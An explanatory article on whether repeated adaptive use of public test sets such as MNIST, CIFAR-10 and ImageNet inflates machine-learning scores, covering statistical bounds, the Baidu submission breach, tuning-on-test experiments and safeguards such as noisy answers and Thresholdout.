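# Whether Repeated Use Wears Out a Public Test Set

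## What a test set guarantees, and what reuse changes

A test set is a collection of labelled examples that researchers keep out of a machine-learning model's training and use afterwards to estimate how well the model will do on new data. In image recognition, each example is a picture with the correct name for what it shows, and the score is the share of pictures the model names correctly. Collecting and labelling examples is expensive, so since the late 1980s the field has relied on a small number of shared public test sets. Popular ones often go through tens of thousands of evaluations, according to Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021). Researchers also use earlier scores to guide the design of new models, a practice that the standard statistical guarantee for test sets does not cover.

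### Training, validation and test data

Practitioners usually divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set. They then compare different versions of the model, such as larger and smaller networks, on the validation set and keep the one that does best. At the end, they use the test set to make a final estimate of the chosen version's performance.

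Keeping the test set separate from the training data matters because a good score on the training data is weak evidence that a program will do well on new data. A program that only stores every training picture with its label gets all of them right, but has to guess on any new picture.

A model's test error is the fraction of test examples it gets wrong. Researchers want to know its population error, which is its error rate over the whole distribution from which the test examples came. They cannot observe the population error directly, so they use the test error in its place. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) observe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning relies on this substitution.

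The estimate applies only to the population the test examples were drawn from. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that the "canoe" pictures in one widely used evaluation set all show kayaks. Even with careful statistics, a score on that class measures how well a model recognises kayaks.

### The guarantee for models fixed in advance

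Take a model whose designers finished it without any contact with the test set. On each test example it is either right or wrong, and the chance that it is wrong equals its population error. The outcomes on different examples are independent of each other. Testing the model on n examples is therefore like tossing a biased coin n times and counting heads, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the count can stray:

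P( |test error − population error| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.014. With 95% probability, the test error lies within 1.4 percentage points of the population error. Test sets are so useful because this holds for any model, whatever its size and however its designers arrived at it. Such a general bound is conservative. For a model that errs on about 1% of examples, the usual approximate interval is only ±0.2 points, as Yadav and Bottou (2019) note in *Cold Case*. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

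If 1,000 models are tested, each has up to a 5% chance of a score that is off by more than 1.4 points, so some of the scores are probably off by that much. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) call this the problem of false discovery and note that with as few as 20 models, a researcher may be unable to rule out that at least one score is misleading.

A wider margin can account for testing many models. The chance that at least one of k scores falls outside the margin is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality becomes 2k exp(−2nt²). For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, the margin at 95% confidence is t = √(ln 40,000 / 20,000), or about 2.3 percentage points. It covers all 1,000 scores at once, so a researcher can pick the highest-scoring model and still trust its score to within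 2.3 points.

Going from one model to 1,000 less than doubles the margin, and a million models would bring it to about 3.0 points. The margin grows as √(log k / n), so it depends only on the logarithm of the number of models. A test set of 10,000 examples would therefore stay reliable for longer than any research community needed it, provided that all k models could have been written down before anyone saw a score.

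### Where the proof fails

Zhang and colleagues describe how ordinary research violates the assumption. A researcher tests a model, f₁, and sees its score, then has an idea for a better one, f₂, builds it, and uses the same test set again.

The proof still holds for f₁. For f₂, it fails at the step that treats the test as a series of independent coin tosses whose bias equals the population error. The design of f₂ depends on the score of f₁, which depends on which examples landed in the test set, so f₂ itself depends on the test set. The chance that f₂ errs on a test example may therefore differ from its population error, and its outcomes on different examples may not be independent. The proof needs both the equality and the independence to apply Hoeffding's inequality. The union bound still holds, since it applies to events of any kind, but one of the terms it adds up is now unknown.

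An artificial example shows the bias. Suppose the labels are "yes" or "no", decided by fair coin flips that have nothing to do with the pictures, so every model has a population error of exactly 50%. The first model, f₁, answers "yes" to everything. If its test error is above 50%, the researcher makes f₂ answer "no" to everything; otherwise, f₂ is the same as f₁. The test error of f₂ can never exceed 50%, and on 10,000 examples it averages about 49.6%. The score improves on average even though the researcher has learned nothing about the pictures, only which label is more common in this test set.

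Researchers use the term "adaptive reuse" for testing new models on a test set after earlier scores on it have influenced their design. Recht and colleagues use "adaptivity gap" for the amount by which such reuse makes the test error understate the population error.

Hardt and Recht recover part of the guarantee by listing every model that the researcher might have built. On 10,000 examples, f₁ can receive 10,001 different scores, from 0 to 10,000 errors. If each score would lead the researcher to one particular f₂, there are at most 10,001 possible versions of f₂. The list of versions does not depend on the test set, even though the test set affects which one the researcher builds. Applying the union bound to f₁ and all its possible successors gives a margin of about 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 for two models fixed in advance.

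The guarantee is therefore still useful after one round of feedback. But each further round can multiply the list of possible models by another 10,001, and in the worst case the guarantee is worthless by the time the number of models tested reaches the number of test examples. The worst case also assumes that the researcher would build a different model for every possible score. In the coin-flip example, the list has only two entries, "always yes" and "always no", so the margin barely widens.

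### An old warning and three famous test sets

The problem of reuse is nearly as old as the practice of holding out test data. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs began scanning 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 writers, and Highleyman later mailed copies to other laboratories on punch cards. One recipient, Woody Bledsoe, trained on the characters from 40 writers and tested on those from the other 10. Hardt and Recht think this may be the first train-test split.

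Richard Duda and Peter Hart also worked on Highleyman's characters, and their 1973 textbook described two mistakes. The crude one was to test a classifier on the data used to design it. The subtler one, which they called "training on the testing data", was to refine a classifier repeatedly in response to its results on the same test data. They warned that this mistake "often escapes attention until new test samples are obtained". A later standard textbook, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

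Researchers instead put their test sets on the internet, as Moritz Hardt notes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, and anyone could evaluate on them as often as they liked. Most of the evidence on the effects of this reuse comes from three image collections.

| Collection | Content | Year | Training examples | Examples for evaluation |
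|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 1994 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs, 10 classes | 2009 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet (competition version) | photographs, 1,000 classes | 2012 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 validation, 100,000 test |

Yadav and Bottou report that MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, perhaps because the computers of the time were slow. The other 50,000 were never distributed, so researchers could not tune anything to them. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of a much larger collection of tiny images, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. The UCI Machine Learning Repository dates CIFAR-10 to 2009.

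ImageNet is a database that appeared in 2009 and eventually held more than 14 million pictures. Researchers who report results "on ImageNet" usually mean the 1,000-class portion from the 2012 round of an annual competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organisers published the test pictures but withheld the labels, and entrants sent their predictions to a server for scoring. Recht and colleagues add that the server accepted only a limited number of submissions, and that the organisers kept the labels secret to reduce adaptive overfitting.

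ImageNet's validation set came with its labels and no limit on its use, and most publications report their accuracy on it. In practice, ImageNet's "test set" is these 50,000 validation pictures, which researchers also use to develop their designs. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still reports results on the validation pictures because the real test labels are not public. The paper used a separate set of 50,000 training pictures for tuning. This keeps the evaluation data out of its own tuning, but does not remove the influence of earlier ImageNet scores on any borrowed designs.

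### Three ways a test loses value

Adaptive reuse is one of three processes that make a test less informative, and discussions of "overfitting to benchmarks" often treat them as one. The clearest example is a prediction contest. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, used competition leaderboards to illustrate the danger. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) later studied more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their place on a public ranking. The entrants never see the answers, and no test example enters their training data, but they use the scores they receive to shape their next submission.

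Exposure is a different problem, in which the test questions or answers themselves get into the training data. Kisel and colleagues show pixel-identical pictures that appear in both the training and validation sets of ImageNet. A model can get these right from memory the first time anyone tests it, without any feedback from earlier tests. The risk is far greater for models trained on text collected from across the internet, because their developers may not know what the collection contains.

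A test set is saturated when scores come so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good models from better ones. This can happen without leaked answers or feedback, and the scores may still be perfectly accurate. On MNIST, the standard example, many ordinary networks now misclassify fewer than 50 of the 10,000 digits, and Zhang and colleagues regard it as more of a sanity check than a benchmark. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) treat saturation as a normal stage in the life of a benchmark, which often ends when somebody publishes a harder version.

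The remedies also differ. New examples of the same kind solve the problem of adaptive reuse, and they solve exposure as long as they stay out of training data. They don't help with saturation, which requires harder questions.

### Three meanings of "used up"

Even when adaptive reuse is the only process involved, saying that researchers have used up a test set can mean several things. The mildest is that the scores are biased. For example, a model with a test error of 5% errs on 6% of new examples. This bias matters to anyone who plans to deploy the model.

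Someone choosing between two models may not need an unbiased score, because a bias that affects both equally leaves their order intact. The ranking is wrong only if the bias favours the worse model by more than the true difference between the two. Yadav and Bottou give a statistical reason to expect rankings to stay reliable longer than scores. When two models are tested on the same examples, many of the same ones are easy or hard for both, so the luck they share from the choice of examples cancels out in a comparison.

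In their example, one model misclassifies 200 of 10,000 digits and another misclassifies 170. Only the weaker model is wrong on 40 of the digits, and only the stronger is wrong on 10. The conclusion that the 170-error model is better holds at 95% confidence even if this is one of up to 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin around the weaker model's 2% error rate has grown to ±0.5 percentage points, too wide to distinguish it from the stronger model's 1.7%. The calculation assumes that all the comparisons were fixed in advance, so its guarantee doesn't cover adaptive reuse. It is still consistent with most results on fresh test data, where scores fall but models mostly keep their order.

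The most drastic way a test set can wear out is for outsiders to reconstruct its labels. If each example has two possible labels, a contestant can change one prediction, resubmit, and tell which label is correct by whether the score rises or falls. Repeating this for every example reveals all the labels. A model that only stored them would score 100% on the test but do no better than guessing on new examples.

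## How researchers tune to a shared test set without meaning to

A research community can adapt its models to a shared test set even if nobody intends to. Suppose a team trains 200 versions of an image classifier for CIFAR-10. The versions differ in their number of layers and in their hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as how much each training step changes the model. The team compares all 200 on the test set and publishes the one with the highest score. A second team downloads the published code, keeps most of its settings, tries 200 changes to one component and publishes its own best result. After ten such rounds, a newcomer who uses the latest code may train one model and test it once, but nearly every choice in that model was kept after comparisons on the same 10,000 pictures.

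*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) describes how this happens on ImageNet. Teams search automatically through large numbers of models, publish only the best and borrow ideas and code from one another, so each published model passes some information about the test set to later models. For example, the designers of the image networks ResNet and DenseNet took their training and testing procedures from AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Some researchers reuse the trained model itself. According to Dehghani and colleagues, most papers that build on the Vision Transformer, an image model from 2020, start from its released parameters and follow the original set-up. Several language papers do the same with BERT, a language model from Google.

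Public software makes this copying easy. Hugging Face's *training script*, a documentation page for a library of image models, lists training settings next to the ImageNet accuracy they produced. *Compress classifier*, an example program for shrinking image models, borrows its main flow from another example program, and its developers say they kept it similar so that users would find it familiar.

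### Implicit training on the test set

Arora and Zhang credit Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors with observing that such borrowing amounts to "implicitly training on the test set". In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues argue that ordinary practice breaks the independence between model and test set that the standard guarantee requires. Their examples include reporting only the best of many models, tuning hyperparameters, selecting input features and deciding when to stop training.

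Arora and Zhang also assume that publications spread this influence between teams. A team's model can therefore depend on a test set that the team has never used.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, compared the problem to p-hacking. A scientist who p-hacks chooses an analysis after looking at the data, then reports a significance level that is valid only for an analysis chosen beforehand.

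These premises fit ordinary research well, but they show only that models depend on the test set, not how strongly. Training adjusts millions of parameters using the label of each example. A test score reduces 10,000 right and wrong answers to one number, which affects the next model only through what researchers decide to do with it.

### Selection on test data in practice

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert's *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) collects examples of direct selection from widely used code. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, scores the model on the validation pictures after every pass through the training data and keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) with the best score. Most papers report their accuracy on those same pictures, so anyone who does so with this code is in effect using the test set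 to choose when to stop training. The code for three later image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels the validation pictures "test" in its printed output.

Language researchers have a similar habit with GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks whose organisers withhold the test labels. BERT's developers searched for the settings that scored best on GLUE's validation set. On the smaller tasks, they also restarted training several times and kept the best run. This is legitimate if the reported score comes from the hidden test set. But the developers of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, used the validation set both to choose the best checkpoint and to report results.

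Researchers can also select a lucky random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Longer training on 500 seeds raised the average to 90.70% but barely reduced the spread. On ImageNet, Picard fine-tuned three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each, and the best and worst seeds differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Computer-vision researchers often treat a difference of that size as a significant advance.

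Picard worries that researchers search through seeds by accident. A small change to a model can alter its score in the same way as a new seed, so someone who tries many changes and keeps the best may only be keeping a lucky result. Peer reviewers then favour the highest scores among more than 10,000 submissions a year to the main vision conferences. Picard used a single evaluation set for each benchmark, so the experiment cannot show how much of the best seed's advantage would remain on new pictures.

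Readers often can't tell whether a score came from a lucky random seed. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) examined 85 language-processing papers and found risky uses of seeds in more than half. One such use is fixing a single seed for replicability, which leaves it unclear whether the score is typical.

### How much of a winning score is luck

The model with the highest test score may be better than its rivals, or it may be lucky in which examples landed in the test set. To see how large the luck can be, take 1,000 models that all have a population accuracy of exactly 95%. On 10,000 test examples, the standard error of each score is

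√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points.

If the models make their errors independently, their scores follow a roughly normal distribution around 95%. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best model therefore scores about 95.7%, a gain of 0.7 points from luck alone. The gain grows slowly with the number of models, from about 0.3 points for the best of 10 to about 0.5 for the best of 100 and about 0.8 for the best of 10,000.

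Real models also differ in quality, which reduces how much luck adds to the winner's score. Suppose their population accuracies are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the luck in their scores has standard deviation σ. On average, luck then makes up a fraction σ² / (s² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average model. With s = 0.5 points and σ = 0.22 points, the best of 1,000 models scores about 1.8 points above average, of which 1.5 points come from quality and 0.3 from luck. That is less than the 0.7 points in the first example because a lucky model now has to beat models that are better. Luck adds even less if the models tend to get the same examples wrong.

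Later models keep the real improvement, but they may not keep the gain that came from luck. An advantage from a lucky seed disappears when another team trains the same design with a different seed, but it may remain if the team starts from the released parameters.

### The Baidu case

The same arithmetic applies to a well-known breach of ImageNet's rules. The Register (2015) reported that the Chinese search company Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58% in 2015, below Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%. The competition's server allowed two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 within five days in March.

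The organisers said the breach gave the team a potentially significant advantage, according to *Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015). Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) reported that Baidu apologised, lost its result and received a one-year ban. The company also dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu. AIwire (2015) reported that Wu denied breaking any rules.

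Two submissions a week would have allowed about 48 over the whole period. On ImageNet's 100,000 test pictures, an error rate of 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. The best of 48 equally good models with independent errors would gain about 0.15 points by luck, and the best of 200 about 0.18. The additional submissions would therefore have gained the team only about 0.03 points by luck alone, and its lead over Google was 0.22. They could have helped more if the team used each score to decide what to submit next.

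### Tuning the same models on validation and test data

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of luck in a controlled experiment with five benchmarks. They used CIFAR-10, a small artificial dataset called MNIST-1D, and three GLUE tasks: RTE (whether one text follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). For each benchmark, they chose eight network designs and ran each design 30 times.

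In each run, the researchers drew a new training sample from the pooled data and split the remaining examples equally into a validation set and a test set. They trained 30 models per run with randomly chosen hyperparameters and seeds, for a total of 36,000 models across all runs. In each run, they picked the model with the best validation accuracy and the one with the best test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set.

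The model picked on test data always scores at least as high on the test set as the model picked on validation data, so the result of interest is the size of the gap. Because the validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same source, both methods pick equally good models on average, and the average gap is entirely due to luck.

| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Mean gain from tuning on the test set (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs with no gain |
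|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 48% |
| RTE | about 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 26% |
| MRPC | about 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 13% |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 20% |

*Ranges cover the eight network designs for each benchmark.*

The gain was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark. It became detectable with about 13 configurations (sets of hyperparameters) on CIFAR-10 and about three on the other benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 it never averaged more than 0.18 points, whereas thirty equally good models with independent errors would have produced a gain of about 0.46 points on a test set of that size.

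One reason for the small gain is that the same model often scored best on both the validation and test sets. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs showed no gain, and in 98% of those runs both methods had picked the same configuration. A larger search made little difference. When the researchers tried 100 configurations of one MNIST-1D network with 10,000 test examples, 53% of runs showed no gain, compared with 57% in the original experiment.

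They also retested the configurations chosen for CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar pictures. The models tuned on validation data averaged 86.16% and those tuned on test data 86.12%, so tuning on test data no longer gave an advantage. For comparison, they trained some models directly on the test examples, and these reached 100% on both image benchmarks. Choosing among 30 configurations closed at most 2.4% of the gap to a perfect score on CIFAR-10, so if this is implicit training on the test set, it is a very weak form.

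In 35 of the 40 combinations, the mean gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the effect is comparable to experimental noise. This comparison understates the harm of tuning on the test set. Noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, so it averages out over repeated runs, whereas tuning on the test set only raises scores.

When all eight designs received the same treatment, their ranking did not change on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 or RTE. On each of MRPC and CoLA, one neighbouring pair swapped places, but the two designs differed by far less than the noise between runs. The best design stayed the same on every benchmark.

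The ranking of models is less reliable if only some researchers tune on the test set. On CIFAR-10, VGG-15 scored 93.58% when tuned on validation data, just behind ResNet-44 at 93.61%. When tuned on test data, VGG-15 scored 93.71%, which put it ahead of the ResNet-44 tuned on validation data. Fregonara and colleagues encourage researchers to disclose when they have tuned on test data.

### Luck in small datasets

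Luck matters more when there are fewer examples. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) simulated common evaluation mistakes on 2,047 tabular datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Each model had to separate two classes and was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Picking the best of ten configurations by test score, rather than one at random, raised the reported AUC by an average of 0.040 and increased it on 92% of the datasets. Unlike the gain in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, this one reflects both luck and real improvement, since the configuration with the highest test score is usually better than a random one.

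To separate the two, Roth also measured the gain from reporting the best of ten random seeds, which averaged 0.045. Roth assumes that models which differ only in their seed are equally good, so that this gain is pure luck. The results for different dataset sizes were:

| Rows | Gain from best of ten configurations (AUC) | Gain from best of ten seeds (AUC) | Estimated share of luck in the configuration gain |
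|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.126 | 0.152 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 88% |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 8% |

On these figures, the gain from selecting on the test set is mostly luck at the median dataset size and mostly real improvement on large datasets. The trend is plausible, but the exact shares are doubtful. Sampling luck should shrink with the square root of the number of rows, so the gain from seeds should fall by about 37% between 2,000 and 5,000 rows. It fell by 88%, but the number of datasets compared also dropped at that point, from 239 to 151.

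Roth acknowledges that the assumption about seeds is untested. In a separate experiment, choosing among ten seeds gained only 0.016 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and nothing for logistic regression, whose training involves no randomness. The study included no neural networks, so its figures do not apply directly to image benchmarks.

Selection does further harm if a lucky score leads researchers to choose a worse model. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning. At each step of a hyperparameter search, the current favourite is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning measures how much worse the latest favourite does on new data than the best favourite up to that point:

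overtuning after t steps = E(t) − min{E(1), …, E(t)}

Here E(s) is the error on new data for the favourite after s steps. A search can have misleading validation scores and still show no overtuning, as long as its final favourite has the lowest error on new data of all its favourites.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed search records from seven earlier studies. Excluding the 38.5% of searches that found almost no improvement to begin with, about 60% showed no overtuning, while about 10% ended with a configuration worse than the one they started from. In one of the studies, the odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. Repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many splits of the data, lowered the odds by almost 40% compared with a single split.

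Fregonara and colleagues drew their configurations at random, but many practical search methods use earlier scores to decide what to try next. In their reanalysis, Schneider and colleagues found that two such methods made overtuning slightly more common than random search did, but about a quarter smaller where it occurred.

### From one search to decades of reuse

These experiments all study one search at a time. Fregonara and colleagues point out that inflation on a real benchmark builds up across many groups, and that trying more configurations within one search does not reproduce this.

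Their design also hides any advantage the models had inherited. They took their eight CIFAR-10 networks from the public leaderboard and included the original CIFAR-10 test images in the pool for their new splits. If these networks had become adapted to those images over years of published scores, both methods of tuning would have benefited equally, so the gap between them would not show it.

Extrapolating from 30 configurations to decades of research is hard because researchers build new models out of earlier ones that scored well, which in principle lets many small pieces of luck add up. In the extreme case, a majority vote among models that each did slightly better than chance on the test set can score far higher than any of them, even if none has learned anything about the task. If researchers only picked the best model from a fixed list, going from 30 models to a million would slightly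 more than double the gain from luck. With equally good models and independent errors, the best of 30 scores about 2.0 standard errors above average, and the best of a million about 4.9.

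## How few scores can ruin a test set

Picking the best model from a fixed list inflates the test score only slowly, while combining the models inflates it much faster. A contestant who knows nothing about a task can use ordinary test scores to build a classifier that appears to do far better than chance.

### A majority vote among coin flips

On a test of n examples with two equally common labels, a contestant submits k classifiers that label each example by coin flip, and notes their scores. The contestant then reverses all the answers of every classifier that scored below 50%, which puts it above 50%. The final submission gives each example the label that most of the k classifiers now give.

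Before any reversal, a classifier's accuracy differs from 50% only by luck, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). After the reversals, every deviation is positive, and the average is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. Each classifier is therefore right on a given test example with a probability of about

1/2 + 0.4/√n,

which is 50.4% for 10,000 examples. Among k votes on one example, the average number of correct votes is k/2 + 0.4k/√n, with a standard deviation of √k/2. The average lies 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations above the k/2 votes needed for a majority, so

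test accuracy of the vote ≈ Φ(0.8√(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. On new examples the coin flips have nothing to do with the labels, reversed or not, and the true accuracy remains 50%.

| Scores used (k) | Majority vote, test accuracy | Best single random classifier, test accuracy | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2% | 51.3% | 50% |
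| 1,000 | 60.0% | 51.6% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 78.8% | 51.9% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99.4% | 52.2% | 50% |

*For a test set of 10,000 examples.*

The 1,000 random classifiers almost certainly all stay within 2.3 points, the margin that holds for 1,000 models fixed in advance. The vote is the only model in the sequence that depends on earlier scores, yet it exceeds that margin more than fourfold.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a version that discards the classifiers scoring below 50% instead of reversing them. This halves the number of votes, so it takes twice as many scores to reach the same result. They simulated a contest with 12,000 random labels, of which the public leaderboard used 4,000. The vote's leaderboard score improved steadily as submissions increased, while its error on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places offered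 no protection, because the method works as long as scores are accurate to about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

A contestant who can see the test examples needs even fewer scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) cites a classical result by Erdős and Rényi that every label of a two-class test with n examples can be recovered from a number of submissions proportional to n/log n. There is also an efficient procedure for doing this. No strategy can do much better, because a score on 10,000 examples has 10,001 possible values and so carries at most 13.3 bits, while the labels contain 10,000 bits. Recovering all of them therefore takes at least 753 scores.

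### The limits for exact scores

While the gap is small, no way of reusing a two-class test set does more harm than the majority vote, up to constant factors. If organisers report exact accuracies, the worst adaptivity gap after k scores is of order √(k/n). For models fixed in advance, the largest error is only of order √(log k / n). The first formula covers every way researchers could use the scores, including strategies that nobody would follow.

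It assumes that each model is simply right or wrong on each example. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, shows that two questions can be enough to ruin a test set when answers on single examples may be fractions. An analyst can design the first question so that the last decimal places of the average encode the whole data set. The analyst then asks what share of the population belongs to that data set. The exact average on the data is 100%, while the true share is close to zero.

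Splitting the test set among the models, an obvious remedy, does not improve the rate. With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, each model would get its own ten examples, so its score would be independent of all earlier scores but far too imprecise to be useful. For k models and n examples, Smith puts the largest error from splitting at order √(k log k / n), slightly worse than the bound for exact scores.

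### Adding noise

Organisers can do better by adding random noise to each score, an idea that comes from research on privacy. An algorithm satisfies differential privacy if changing one person's record, or here one test example, barely changes the probability of any output. Formally, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets x and x′ that differ in one example and any set of outputs A,

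P(M(x) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ A) + δ.

Small values of ε and δ mean strong protection. To see why the definition limits overfitting, suppose the organisers replace one test picture with another random one before they give any feedback. The removed picture is now unseen, but the researcher still builds any given model with almost the same probability, so on average the model does almost as well on that picture when it is unseen as when it is in the test set. For small ε, the expected adaptivity gap is at most about ε + δ.

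The definition also suits repeated testing for two other reasons. Anything a researcher derives from private feedback is just as private, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about the researcher. Privacy also weakens slowly as feedback accumulates, with ε growing only by a factor of about √k after k answers.

These properties determine how much noise to add. Changing one example moves a score by at most 1/n, so noise with standard deviation σ gives each score an ε of roughly 1/(nσ). After k scores, the gap can reach about √k/(nσ), while the noise itself causes an error of about σ. The two are equal when σ² = √k/n, so the best achievable error by this method is of order

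k^(1/4) / √n.

In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), Bassily, Nissim and colleagues proved this rate up to logarithmic factors. They also showed that the protection holds with high probability for all the answers at once, not only on average.

For 1,000 scores on 10,000 examples, the formula gives noise of 5.6 percentage points. By chance, a random classifier's accuracy typically differs from 50% by only about 0.5 points, so the contestant in the majority-vote example would reverse the wrong classifiers almost as often as the right ones. The vote's accuracy on the test set would fall from 60% to about 50.9%.

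Such noise would also make most benchmarks useless, since competing models often differ by less than a point. Ignoring constants, a test set of n examples can guarantee an error of at most α for about α²n adaptive questions with exact scores, and about α⁴n² with noisy scores. With 10,000 examples and an error of five points, the guarantee covers about 25 questions with exact scores and 625 with noisy ones. With an error of one point, both formulas give a single question. Noise therefore helps most when the test set is large or the required accuracy is low.

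### Questions that defeat every efficient method

Adding noise to the answers lets a test set of n examples support on the order of n² adaptive questions at constant accuracy. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that efficient methods can answer at most slightly more than n³ questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to order n², so no efficient method can do much better than adding noise.

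Both proofs construct an analyst who knows the population but not which examples the organisers hold. The analyst uses a fingerprinting code, a tool for catching film pirates that gives every buyer a differently marked copy so that the seller can trace an illegal one. The hidden examples take the place of the pirates. Accurate answers to a batch of questions reveal one hidden example, which the analyst leaves out of later questions while looking for the next. Hardt and Ullman's version takes about n rounds of roughly n² questions each. Steinke and Ullman use a code that adapts during the questioning, which reduces the total to about n². Once the analyst has found nearly all the examples, they can easily ask a question on which those examples do not represent the population.

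The results rest on several assumptions:

- The method that answers the questions runs in a practical (polynomial) amount of time.
- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The analyst needs them to encrypt the questions, so that the answering method cannot learn about the population from the questions themselves.
- Each example has enough features that the sample cannot cover most of the possible combinations. Images easily meet this condition.
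- The method answers most questions accurately. In Steinke and Ullman's proof, somewhat more than half is enough.

Steinke and Ullman also prove a version without the first two assumptions, but it needs each example to have about n² features, or 100 million for a test set of 10,000. If computing time does not matter and the number of possible examples is limited, the error can again depend only on the logarithm of k. Smith describes such a method, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible examples, which rules it out for images.

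These theorems have little bearing on ordinary benchmarks. An analyst who already knows the population does not need a test set, and for 10,000 examples, n² is 100 million questions. The theorems matter for the design of safeguards because they show that no practical method can give every analyst accurate answers to an unlimited series of questions, so a safeguard that lasts longer has to leave many questions unanswered.

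### Thresholdout

One way to answer less is to consult the holdout set only when the training data are misleading. Dwork and colleagues call their algorithm for this Thresholdout. The analyst has free access to the training set, while the algorithm guards the holdout set. It starts with a threshold T, such as 0.04, and a budget B, and handles each model as follows:

1. Compute the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
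2. If the two differ by less than T plus some random noise, report the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise, report the holdout accuracy with noise added, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

In step 2, the analyst learns only that the two accuracies roughly agree, since anyone with the training set could have computed the reported number. Only disagreements reveal much about the holdout set, so only they use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues proved that the required holdout size grows with the logarithm of the total number of questions and, apart from logarithmic factors, with the square root of B. The number of questions can therefore be exponential in n, as long as the budget stays well below n².

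They tested the algorithm on artificial data with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables. The variables were random noise and the labels were coin flips. Their simulated analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then chose the remaining variables with the largest training correlations and combined their votes to predict the label.

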